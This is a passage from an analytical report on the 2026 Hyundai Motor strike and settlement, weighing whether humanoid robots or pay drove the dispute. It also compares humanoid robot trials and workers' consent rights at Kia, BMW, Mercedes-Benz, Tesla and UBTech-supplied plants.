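Yoo called the strike the first over the introduction of a humanoid robot. The Thai news site ประชาไท reported in a July 2026 headline that the strikers were demanding a right to decide on the robots' use. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) repeated the Journal's claim but added that the two sides also disagreed about wages and bonuses.

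Hyundai disputed such reports in July. In a statement to Ars Technica, it said the union's demands focused on wages, bonuses and a later retirement age (*Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026). The company said the possible use of robots at its Korean sites was not part of the negotiations (Darth Sahara, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, 2026). It added that Atlas would start work in Georgia in 2028.

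The statement may be literally true, because Hyundai had no dated plan for Atlas in Korea to negotiate, but it was misleading about the talks. The union had asked Hyundai to guarantee jobs and working conditions when it introduces AI, and the two sides had discussed the subject since June. On 3 August 설 still described job security under AI and robots as a key issue.

The August agreement is further evidence against Hyundai's account. It included a promise to discuss employment when the company starts new businesses. In AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), Reuters described this promise as the response to the union's demands on AI. The two sides are unlikely to have settled a demand they had not discussed. Hyundai also had a commercial reason to play down the connection, since a public fight over Atlas could worry investors before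 Boston Dynamics' expected stock-market listing.

The union's earlier statements support the robot explanation too. In January it threatened to keep the robots out unless the company reached an agreement with it. In June Lee reported that it was ready to strike for job protection against Atlas. This is good reason to think that robots worried the union, but it does not show that the union stayed on strike in July and August because of them.

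Korean reports from the strike period point mainly to money and retirement as the issues in dispute. After the failed talks of 18 August, Choi named the main disputes as the regular bonus, the reinstatement of dismissed members and the retirement age. Herald Economy's list of disputes, published after the settlement, also included base pay and the performance bonus, but not AI. At the Seoul rally, Lee Jong-cheol said the strike was meant to win members a fair reward for their efforts.

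Kim Pil-soo thought the talks were unusually difficult because a recent bonus deal at Samsung Electronics had convinced Hyundai's union that it could get more by fighting to the end. He also did not mention robots in his explanation.

The timing also fits the pay explanation better. Hyundai and the union had partly agreed on a joint response to AI before the first strike, and the union then rejected the company's pay offer. It lengthened the strikes while that offer stayed the same and ended them when the company improved it. The final agreement again provided for a joint response to AI and for talks, so six weeks of strikes seem to have changed the terms on money much more than those on robots.

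The evidence therefore suggests that the strikes were mainly over pay, bonuses and retirement, and that protection against AI was a secondary demand. The Wall Street Journal's word "addressing" is defensible, and these may have been the first car strikes to include such a demand, since carmakers had only recently begun to test humanoids. But Hyundai could probably have prevented the strikes by meeting the union's pay demands on 8 July without offering anything more on AI, and probably not by offering a guarantee against AI without more money.

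## The August 2026 settlement

Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative agreement early on 25 August 2026, 111 days after the pay talks began, and members ratified it on 31 August. Workers got more money and a promise of 500 new production jobs. The company promised to keep the union informed about robots, and the two sides promised to respond jointly to new technology. No published account of the deal mentions a union veto, a job guarantee or a limit on robots.

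### The pay terms

Base pay rose by 100,000 won a month, including seniority raises. The union had asked for 149,600 won on top of those raises, so the settlement fell short of its demand by more than 49,600 won a month. Each worker also got a bonus of 400 percent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 shares and 500,000 won in welfare points. The summer holiday allowance will rise from 800,000 to 1 million won in 2027.

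The company's final offer was its fifth, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*, and added only 2,000 won a month in base pay and 500,000 won in cash to the fourth. The total improvement since 8 July, before the strikes, was worth almost 5 million won in the first year to a worker with a base wage of about 3.1 million won a month. That is more than twice the 1.92 million won in lost wages that the press had estimated, so the strikes probably paid off for most members. A worker about to retire could still have lost more in severance pay.

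The deal gave workers less than the 2025 one, which had the same rise in base pay but a larger bonus and twice as many shares. The union valued the new package at 40.84 million won per member, Herald Economy reported. Only 1.2 million won of that comes from a year of higher base pay, and most of the rest is a bonus. For the whole membership, the package comes to about 1.6 trillion won, roughly half of what the union had wanted as a performance bonus alone.

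### The vote

Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, gives the full result.

| | Members | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| For | 19,183 | 61.55% |
| Against | 11,914 | 38.23% |
| Invalid | 69 | 0.22% |
| Did not vote | 8,472 | |

Approval was higher than in 2025, when 53 percent of 36,208 voters, or about 19,200 people, backed that year's deal. The number of supporters hardly changed, but their share rose because turnout and votes against both fell by about 5,000. Some opponents may not have voted because they saw no point in rejecting the deal after weeks of lost pay.

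The ballot covered the whole package. Like the strike vote in June, it reveals little about what members thought of the terms on robots.

### The terms on robots and AI

Hyundai and the union agreed that physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots, is essential to the company. 함 (2026) reported in *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도* that they called introducing such technology a condition of the company's survival. 홍 (2026) worded this slightly more mildly in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, as essential for securing competitiveness.

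The company also agreed to share its progress on new businesses and technologies, and The Korea Times quoted its promise to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes". The two sides agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry. 권 and 황 described this as a joint response during the introduction of the technology, which suggests that the two sides would discuss how to bring in robots rather than whether to.

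The table compares these terms with what the union wanted in January and in the pay talks.

| Subject | The January letter | The pay talks | The settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union approval | No robot without a labour-management agreement | Not in the published demand | Not in the published terms |
| Jobs | A warning of an "employment shock" | A guarantee of employment and working conditions when Hyundai introduces AI | 500 hires, and talks about employment when Hyundai starts new businesses |
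| Replacing workers | An accusation that Hyundai wanted robots to cut its wage bill | AI must not be a means of replacing workers | No rule against it |
| Information and talks | A complaint about "one-way traffic" | Joint discussions about job insecurity | Shared information and a joint response |
| View of the technology | Workers would welcome it "under no circumstances" | None stated | Essential to the company |
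| Number of robots | No limit requested | No limit requested | No limit |

The union came closest to getting what it wanted on access to information. In January it had complained that management was acting alone, and the company has now promised to tell it about new projects. The promise could be useful if Hyundai gives notice early enough. For example, if the union learns a year in advance which stations a robot will take over, it can bargain over transfers before the company has bought the machines.

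But the settlement does not meet the January condition, which Yoo reported as requiring prior agreement between labour and management. The Korean reports use the words for sharing (*gongyu*) and joint response (*gongdong daeeung*), not the word for agreement (*hapui*). Nothing in the published terms stops the company from going ahead if it shares its plan and the union objects.

The terms may be weaker than the special accord on consultation that 이데일리 reported in July was close, since agreeing to share information does not oblige a company to hear the union's view. Reports of the August deal do not mention the accord by name, but "joint response" may have been meant to include consultation.

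The demand for a job guarantee also went unmet. At the eighth round of talks in June, the union had insisted that Hyundai must not use AI to replace workers (헤럴드경제, *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*), but the settlement would allow Hyundai to do so. The Investor described the deal as an agreement on job security related to AI and robots, though the terms it listed covered only information and cooperation.

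The union also made a concession by declaring robots essential to the company's survival, which will make it harder for the union to reject them outright. Management can quote that declaration in later talks, and a court could consider it if the union ever claimed a right of consent under the collective agreement and refused every robot. But the 2026 round did not revise that agreement, so the union keeps whatever rights the agreement's clause on new technology gives it.

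### 500 hires and 4,000 retirements

Hyundai promised to hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. Money Today's *After a full-scale strike, Hyundai Motor's performance bonus comes to light* (2026) described the first 200 as workers for key positions. The hiring promise was a concession, since in July 양 had listed hiring among the hardest issues, and the company had wanted to keep its staffing flexible.

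Lee of The Korea Times presented the hires as a way to ease fears of job losses from robots. The hires are too few to stop the workforce from shrinking. According to 권 and 황, more than 2,000 production workers reach retirement age each year, so over two years the company will replace about one in eight of them.

Under the 2025 settlement, Hyundai can rehire retirees for one year and then for a second, The Asia Business Daily reported. The number who stay on this way is not public. The following calculation assumes that, from 2025 on, 2,000 people retire each year and half of them stay for the full two years.

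| | 2027 | 2028 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular workers who retire | −2,000 | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| New hires | +200 | +300 | +500 |
| **Change in regular workers** | **−1,800** | **−1,700** | **−3,500** |
| Retirees who start a rehiring contract | +1,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |
| Rehired retirees who leave for good | −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |
| **Change in everyone at work** | **−1,800** | **−1,700** | **−3,500** |

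Rehiring keeps the workforce larger, in this example by 2,000 people, but it does not slow the decline, because each retiree who stays on replaces one who finishes a second year and leaves. The decline would slow only if more retirees stayed, they stayed longer, or the number of retirements rose.

It also gives Hyundai another way to cut staff without dismissing any regular employees. If the company stopped rehiring at the start of 2027 but honoured existing contracts, another 1,000 people would leave by the end of that year and 1,000 more by the end of 2028, bringing the total decline to 5,500.

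The union would lose about 3,500 members in either case, because rehired retirees were not members in 2025. Its membership would fall 9 percent in two years from the August 2026 level of 39,638, with no layoffs and no humanoid robots. The calculation leaves out people who retire in late 2026, those who quit for other reasons, and any hires beyond the 500.

The union had already shrunk at a similar pace, losing about 8,900 members between 2021 and 2026, or 1,800 a year. Hyundai had also agreed in an earlier round of talks to hire 500 production workers the next year and 300 the year after, in addition to 700 from the previous year's talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Labor-Management Tentative Agreement on Wage and Working Conditions*. Membership fell despite those promises, and the 2026 promise is smaller.

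Hyundai may be able to manage with 3,500 fewer people even without robots. Ulsan could make about 140,000 fewer cars a year as production of the Tucson and Palisade hybrids moves to the United States. At Ulsan's 2024 rate of 49 cars per worker, those cars account for nearly 2,900 jobs. It will therefore be difficult to tell from the size of the workforce whether automation is eliminating jobs in Korea, and the number of workers per car will be a better measure.

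### Rebuilding Plant 1 and Line 42

The hires come as Hyundai prepares a large reorganization in Ulsan. From September 2027 it will demolish and rebuild Plant 1 and Line 42, the second line of Plant 4. These lines build the electric Ioniq 5 and Kona and the Porter, a small truck. 황 (2026) reported in *현대차 울산공장 '미래 모빌리티 기지'로 재편···EV 생산·AI 전환* that the company plans to use AI-based manufacturing in every process there.

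The work will take about 40 months, so the new lines should open around the beginning of 2031. Until then, workers on the old lines need other jobs. The June 2026 deal gives them priority in three rounds of transfers and a right to return. 황 reported on 8 July that, because of the rebuilding, Hyundai planned to move production of 50,000 export Avantes from Ulsan to Asan and to start converting the Asan plant in late July.

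Retirements make the transfers easier. At 2,000 a year, about 6,700 production workers will retire during the 40 months, and displaced workers can take some of their places. This is presumably one reason Hyundai promised so few hires.

The workers with the highest priority for transfers, born from 1966 to 1968, turn 60 between 2026 and 2028. They will have left before the new lines open, even if Hyundai rehires them for two years. The transfer lets them finish their careers without interruption, but the right to return is worthless to them. That right matters much more to younger workers, but its value will depend on how many people the new lines need. 헤럴드경제 reported that if too few people return, Hyundai will fill the gap with transfers and new hires. In a more automated plant, the greater worry is that more people will want to return than the company needs.

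The two sides had also not agreed on workers' pay during the shutdown. The union wanted Hyundai to maintain jobs and wages throughout, with long paid leave and limits on transfers without workers' consent. The company argued that 40 months of paid leave would be expensive and disrupt production, and preferred to move workers to other plants.

The most useful part of the June deal for the robot dispute may be the requirement that Hyundai explain each stage of the rebuilding to the union, including equipment installation and test runs, and follow collective bargaining procedures. The union should therefore hear about any humanoids planned for the new lines before they arrive. Hyundai has announced no such plan, but the lines are due to open about a year after the group's target date for Atlas to assemble components in Georgia, and designing a line for robots is cheaper than adding them later.

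### Retirement at 65, damages claims and the bonus

The retirement age stays at 60 for now. 함 reported that if the National Assembly raises it, Hyundai will apply the change immediately and will not expand its wage peak system, which reduces older workers' pay in their last years before retirement. The Korea Times and The Investor gave the new age as 65.

Hyundai would have to obey a new retirement law anyway, so the promise mainly protects older workers' pay. The law could affect the size of the workforce much more than the 500 hires. If it raised the retirement age by one year at the start of 2028, almost nobody would retire that year, and Hyundai would gain 300 regular workers instead of losing 1,700.

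Later retirement would also make robots more contentious. As long as 2,000 people retire each year, Hyundai can introduce robots and reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone. If retirements stopped for a few years, the company would have to keep workers it did not need, move them, or dismiss them.

Hyundai also agreed to withdraw ten provisional attachments, court orders that freeze assets so that money is available if a claim succeeds. It had obtained them while seeking damages over union activities. Lee put their total at 21.37 billion won, using the union's data. *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) reported that the withdrawal covered both damages claims and attachments. The difference matters because a company can unfreeze someone's assets and still pursue the lawsuit. In either case, the promise covers existing cases and does not protect workers who block a robot or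 a test car in future.

The two sides agreed only to resolve the question of dismissed union members through concessions and further discussion. They postponed the increase in the regular bonus, from 750 to 800 percent, to the 2027 contract talks, where they also expect to discuss the monthly salary system.

### Judgments of the deal

권 and 황 saw the settlement as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got employment. They thought Hyundai needed a way to introduce robots without provoking fears about jobs, and that the union needed protection against sudden job losses more than it needed to stop the robots.

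This account describes the motives well but makes the exchange sound more complete than it was. The union accepted that robots are essential, but it did not approve any particular robot, and Hyundai had no dated plan for Atlas in Korea. In return, the union got 500 jobs, an eighth of the number that retirements will remove. Nothing in the published terms would prevent a sudden loss of jobs after 2028, when the hiring promise ends and Atlas is due to have started work in Georgia.

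함 was also fairly positive, and considered it significant that the two sides had put their joint response in writing. Money Today was more sceptical. It judged that the deal had only partly addressed the main disputes and that the issues behind the strikes would return in 2027. It was referring to the bonus and the retirement age, but the same applies to the dispute over robots.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) criticised the settlement most harshly. It argued that the union's leaders had limited the strikes to protect the company and that the promises on hiring and retirement were "not worth the paper" they were written on. The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that wants workers to break with the existing unions, so its view of the leaders was predictable.

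The site was right that the hiring promise is small compared with past job losses, which it put at nearly 10,000 in a decade. It also had reason to distrust the union's valuation of the deal. It reported that the union had valued the 2024 settlement at more than 50 million won per worker, while a company insider put it at about 10 million. The figures may differ because a bonus that workers receive every year in some form can be counted as a gain or as normal pay.

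Its claim that the union "imposed" the contract is much weaker, since members could have rejected the deal and 11,914 voted to do so. The site also misstated what the strikes achieved by comparing the final rise in base pay with a company offer of 80,000 won, although Hyundai had offered 89,000 won before the strikes and 98,000 won shortly before the end. The firm, dated promise of 500 jobs also has some value, although it isn't a promise about robots.

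The union in effect settled for money and postponed the question of robots. This was reasonable in August 2026, because Hyundai had not said where in Korea it might use Atlas and members were losing pay with every strike. But when the union returns to the question, it will have fewer members, and the company will know more about what Atlas can do.

### Since the ratification

Hyundai and the union kept fighting over changes on the production line in the first months after the settlement. 김재성 reported that in the November dispute over the Genesis test cars, Hyundai counted 24 hours and 25 minutes of lost production that it would not pay for. The settlement's promise of a joint response to new technology may not cover a hybrid version of an existing car, but the dispute was about staffing, as a dispute over robots probably would be.

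On 3 December Hyundai formally opened its new electric-car plant in Ulsan. It had planned to start production there in early 2026 but delayed the start because demand for electric cars was weak. The body shop has 546 robots, according to *현대차 울산EV공장 로봇이 차체 나르고 AI가 흠집 잡는다* (권, 2026).

Automation at the plant extends well into final assembly. 설 watched a large robot arm use cameras to position and fit the ceiling lining of a Genesis GV90, with no worker holding the part. Robots also mount the door hinges and the front module that contains the headlamps. Workers fit the door trim, attach the emblems, inspect the paint and the gaps between panels, and repair faults.

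None of these machines is a humanoid, but they do some of the assembly work traditionally done by hand. Hyundai plans to use production methods from this plant at its other Korean sites, so Ulsan's workers may lose tasks to fixed robots with cameras long before Atlas arrives. The union's January letter was about humanoids, but the information Hyundai promised in August covers new technology in general, so the union can reasonably ask about these machines too.

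## Humanoid robots at Kia and other carmakers

Other carmakers have tried humanoid robots both in plants where workers have strong legal rights and in plants with no union. Most of these programmes were still trials in 2026, so they are better evidence of where companies choose to test humanoids than of what happens when a company wants to install thousands.

### Kia

Kia (2026) told investors in April that it plans to bring Atlas to its own factory in Georgia in 2029, a year after the robot goes to the Metaplant. It has not named an exact task, but its president, Song Ho-sung, said in May that Atlas would start with difficult and physically demanding assembly work, according to the Miami Herald's *Kia to deploy Atlas robots first in toughest factory jobs*. He added that the production systems and factory structures are the same, so if Atlas can handle a process at one plant, it could do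 it at others. If that is also true of Kia's Korean plants, Kia could use Atlas there with little further development.

In September 2025, more than four months before the Hyundai union's letter, Kia's Korean union asked for an "AI Committee" to discuss how to protect jobs and workers' rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*. Management preferred to use the existing Employment Stability Committee, where the two sides already discuss matters such as each plant's output. An unnamed industry insider suggested that a new committee would also create more posts for union officials.

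Kia's union asked for much more in 2026, when both pay and the collective agreement were up for negotiation and it could try to write its protections into the contract. It wanted a guarantee of total employment and a requirement that Kia's board get the union's agreement for investments in Korea and abroad (Kim, 2026, *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push*). Read literally, the second demand would have let the union veto spending on robots in Georgia, which goes further than the condition in the Hyundai union's letter.

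The union got far less. On 25 August the two sides signed an accord on job security alongside the pay deal. They promised to prevent serious accidents, respond jointly to changes in the industry, make the company more competitive and work together for secure jobs (송, 2026, *"파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의*). The accord treats secure jobs as a hoped-for result of Kia's success, not as a condition for bringing in new technology. Neither 송 nor Financial News' *Kia reaches tentative wage agreement for sixth straight year* (2026) lists a guarantee of total employment or a right of consent among the terms.

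Timing may partly explain the weak terms on robots that Hyundai's union got, because its contract was not open for negotiation in 2026. Kia's contract was open that year, but its union still did not get a guarantee.

Kia's union threatened to strike but settled without doing so. In July, 82 percent of all members voted for industrial action, and the union called partial strikes of two to four hours a shift for 26 to 28 August. It reached a deal the day before the strikes were due to start, the same day as Hyundai's deal. Members approved the pay terms with 64.1 percent in favour and the contract with 63.1 percent, as Kim (2026) reported in *Base Pay Up by 100,000 Won*.

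Kia's rise in base pay was the same as Hyundai's, and so were its total bonuses, at 400 percent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won. Kia's union members probably benefited from the strikes at Hyundai without losing any wages, so the lack of a strike at Kia is weak evidence that they worried less about robots.

The union at GM Korea, where management has used an AI agent called Glean since 2025, made a similar demand. It asked for a joint say over the use of AI and a new committee to oversee automation at suppliers, according to *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns* (Kwon, 2026).

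### BMW in South Carolina

The best-documented humanoid in a car factory is Figure 02, made by the Californian company Figure AI. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, it took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It had to load three parts in each cycle, to within 5 millimetres. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours, from which one can work out an average rate:

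**90,000 parts ÷ 1,250 hours = 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds**

At three parts per cycle, that is 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The job required one every 84 seconds, so the average was only 56 percent of the required pace.

This does not prove that the robot was slow, because it may have spent time waiting for parts, for the welding robots or for a stopped line to restart. The totals also work out to three parts for each of the 30,000 cars, so the rate may depend more on how many cars needed the parts than on how fast the robot could load them.

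The robot ran daily for about six months of what is usually described as an 11-month deployment. Figure AI itself mentions six months, and 1,250 hours is 25 weeks at ten hours a day, five days a week. Fortune (2025) reported that the robot had practised only outside production hours until some time in March 2025. In February, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations", but a BMW spokesperson said that a single robot was working there at any one time, on one task.

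The hourly rate also leaves out most of what BMW would need to know to tell whether Figure 02 was cheaper than a worker. Figure AI aimed for the robot to load parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, with nobody stepping in during a shift, but it published these targets without the results. At 24 cycles an hour, 99 percent accuracy would mean two or three bad cycles in a ten-hour shift. The forearm failed most often, but Figure AI did not give the failure rate or say how many people looked after the robot.

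BMW reported that its employees took great interest in the robot and soon accepted it as part of everyday work. According to Torka in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, the company deliberately chose the body shop, which was already highly automated. Workers there had less reason to object than assembly-line workers, since people still do most of the jobs on an assembly line.

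Spartanburg's American workers have no union contract or works council, so their acceptance of humanoid robots is poor evidence for Chea's claim about European unions. The United Auto Workers, the main American car union, has long struggled to organise foreign-owned plants in the South, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Volkswagen Workers Ratify Landmark Union Contract* (2026). The union's contract at Volkswagen's Tennessee plant, which included job protections, was a rare exception.

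In June 2026 BMW and Figure AI started a new project at Spartanburg with the next model, Figure 03. The robot does parts sequencing, which is also the first job planned for Atlas. Torka explained in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 moves unsorted parts from large containers into a trolley. Hyundai had tested an earlier Atlas on similar work in fall 2025, so BMW is not necessarily ahead. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration", and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes it as a test, so it was not yet regular production.

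### BMW in Leipzig

BMW's Leipzig plant is a better test of how humanoids do where workers have strong rights. In December 2025 the company first tried AEON there, a robot from the Zürich-based Hexagon Robotics, and it began the main pilot in summer 2026. AEON is 1.65 metres tall and can walk or roll on wheels. It can carry only 8 kilograms for longer periods, according to heise online's *Pilot project*, compared with 30 for Atlas. Particle.news' *BMW to Pilot Hexagon AEON Humanoid Robots at Leipzig Plant This Year* put the number of robots at two.

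The robots are learning to handle parts for high-voltage batteries. They also scan car bodies for faults, a job that employees have done until now. The plant's head, Petra Peterhänsel, said nobody needed to worry about losing their job to the humanoids and that staff would take on other tasks, stol.it reported. Michael Ströbel, who is responsible for digitalisation in BMW's production, planned to finish the pilot by the end of 2026 and then extend the technology to other uses and plants.

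Peterhänsel's assurance covers only job losses caused by humanoids. BMW plans to cut up to 8,000 jobs worldwide for other reasons, according to IG Metall's *FAQ on the Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026). If jobs disappear at Leipzig in the next few years, it may be hard to tell which ones the robots replaced.

### What a German works council can block

German car workers' union, usually IG Metall, bargains over pay and can call strikes. Employees at each plant, including those outside the union, also elect a works council. The council cannot call a strike, but the Works Constitution Act gives it the following powers.

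| Decision | The council's power |
|---|---|
| Buying robots and planning where to use them | Information and consultation |
| Using cameras or software that can monitor employees | Agreement |
| Safety rules, where the law leaves the company a choice | Agreement |
| Start and end of shifts | Agreement |
| Retraining, when new technology makes employees' skills inadequate | Agreement |
| Moving an employee to a different job | Consent, which it can refuse only for reasons listed in the Act |
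| Large job cuts | Negotiation over the cuts, and usually a compensation plan it can enforce |

The council therefore cannot stop a company from buying a humanoid, but it can delay the robot's use. Humanoids navigate with cameras, and German courts apply the rule on monitoring to any device capable of recording what employees do, even if the company does not intend to watch them. If the company switches the robots on without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop their use.

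When the Act requires an agreement and the two sides cannot reach one, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision, which limits the delay. The committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. It can set rules for the cameras, such as a ban on using recordings to discipline anyone, but it cannot give the council a permanent veto over the robots.

Even so, German councils have more power over new technology than Korean employees, who by law have only a right to be consulted on most of it. The councils also have better access to expertise, because one that has to assess the introduction of AI can bring in an outside expert at the company's expense. IG Metall already treats humanoids as a kind of AI. Gerst, who works on policy at the union, lists them under "physical AI". In the 2026 talks at Hyundai, an independent expert with access to the Georgia test results could have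 helped the union estimate which jobs were at risk.

Works councils often settle these matters in a works agreement, a written contract with the company. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, by Ranft and Wannöffel, contains model wording for one on AI. BMW's announcement of the Leipzig pilot does not mention the works council, but the council almost certainly had to agree to rules for the cameras.

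### Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz owns a stake in Apptronik, the American maker of the Apollo humanoid robot. In January 2026 it was testing Apptronik's robots at a couple of its German factories, Axios reported. Chea described another trial at the Mercedes plant in Kecskemét, Hungary, where Apollo worked in logistics and production.

The German trials are more informative about workers' consent than the Hungarian one, because Hungarian companies must ask the works council for its opinion on new technology but need not follow it. In Germany, Mercedes, like BMW, needs an agreement with the works council on the cameras. These trials suggest that German councils are willing to let companies test humanoids, but the trials, like the one in Leipzig, are too small to threaten many jobs.

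### Tesla

In January 2026, Tesla was testing its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Texas and building a production line there with a target capacity of a million robots a year, more than 30 times Hyundai Motor Group's target for Atlas. Producing robots in large numbers would not by itself mean that Optimus had regular work in Tesla's car plants.

Tesla has no company-wide union, but its factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, has a works council. In 2026 the factory's management asked employees to help train Optimus by having their movements recorded, according to mind HR's *Germany*, which cites a memo obtained by the newspaper Handelsblatt. This probably requires the council's consent, because equipment that records workers' movements can also monitor them.

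IG Metall's *metall 4/2026* (2026) reported that the union is challenging the plant's works council election. Under German law, a council normally stays in office while the courts consider such a challenge. If the union wins, the employees will have to elect a new council. The union and the council may therefore disagree about Optimus, and a company could have the council's agreement without the union's support.

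A works council's legal powers are also harder to remove than rights that exist only in a contract. On 30 September 2026 Volkswagen announced that it would end 10 of its 13 internal collective agreements, mind HR reported. The company can end an agreement by giving notice, but only parliament can change the Works Constitution Act. The employers' federation is trying to have the councils' rights reduced.

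### UBTech's robots in China

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, sent its Walker S1 to one of the carmaker BYD's factories for training in 2024. Chea reported that by January 2026 UBTech had placed dozens of robots at plants run by Geely, Volkswagen and Audi, and had more than 500 advance orders. Industriemagazin's *China gegen Europas Industrie* reported that companies in China were already bringing humanoids into factories, while manufacturers in Europe were still looking for dependable uses.

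It is hard to judge from these figures how much work the robots do, because a robot in training may contribute nothing to production and a robot ordered in advance is not yet in a factory. UBTech's programme has more robots than BMW's, but BMW and Figure AI have published more about what their robot did.

Chinese workers have little power to refuse the robots. The only legal unions belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls. Companies must consult employees about some workplace rules, but they don't need union consent to install machines.

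### Unions and the pace of adoption

The table gives each programme's latest reported status. For Mercedes-Benz, Tesla's Texas plant and UBTech, this dates from January 2026.

| Site | Robot | Task | Scale and status | Worker representation | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia, Korea | Atlas | Not announced | No date | Strong unions | Depends on the contracts |
| Metaplant, Georgia | Atlas | Parts sequencing | Training; first use due in 2028 | No union contract | No |
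| Kia, Georgia | Atlas | Demanding assembly work | Due in 2029 | No union contract | No |
| BMW Spartanburg | Figure 02, then Figure 03 | Loading metal parts, then parts sequencing | One robot at a time in the finished pilot; new trial since June 2026 | No union contract | No |
| BMW Leipzig | AEON | Battery parts, scanning car bodies | Pilot, reportedly with two robots | Union and works council | Probably, for cameras and safety rules |
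| Mercedes-Benz, Germany | Apptronik's robots | Not specified | Trials | Union and works councils | Probably, for cameras and safety rules |
| Mercedes-Benz Kecskemét | Apollo | Logistics and production | Trial | Union and works council | No, only consultation |
| Tesla, Texas | Optimus | Logistics | Trial | No union | No |
| Tesla Grünheide | Optimus | Learning from workers' movements | Request to employees | Works council, election disputed | Probably, for recording workers |
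| BYD, Geely, Volkswagen and Audi plants | UBTech's Walker robots | Training at BYD; otherwise not specified | Dozens of robots | Party-controlled unions | No |

Companies seem to prefer to introduce humanoids first where workers can't block them. BMW used them in South Carolina before Leipzig, and Hyundai Motor Group chose Georgia before Korea. But strong worker representation has not kept humanoids out of German plants, at least for trials. IG Metall and the works councils have more pressing issues to bargain over, such as the job cuts at BMW, and a handful of robots gives them little reason to fight.

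Carmakers with weak union representation have not adopted humanoid robots quickly either. Tesla did not need a union's permission to deploy Optimus widely at its Texas plant, yet it was still running a trial there at the start of 2026. After Figure 02 finished its work at Spartanburg, BMW began another trial instead of ordering a large fleet. So far, the robots' limited abilities have probably slowed adoption more than unions have.

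These cases are too few and too different to prove this. Spartanburg and Leipzig are both BMW plants, but they use different robots for different work, and BMW came to Leipzig with experience from Spartanburg. If one plant moves faster, the works council is only one possible reason. American robot makers also have practical reasons to test near their own engineers, whatever rights the workers have.

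The published cases may also understate unions' influence. A carmaker that dropped a plan because it expected a union to object would have little reason to announce it, so that plan would be missing from the table. None of these companies has yet asked a strong union or works council to accept as many humanoids as Hyundai Motor Group plans to put in its plants, which is more than 25,000.
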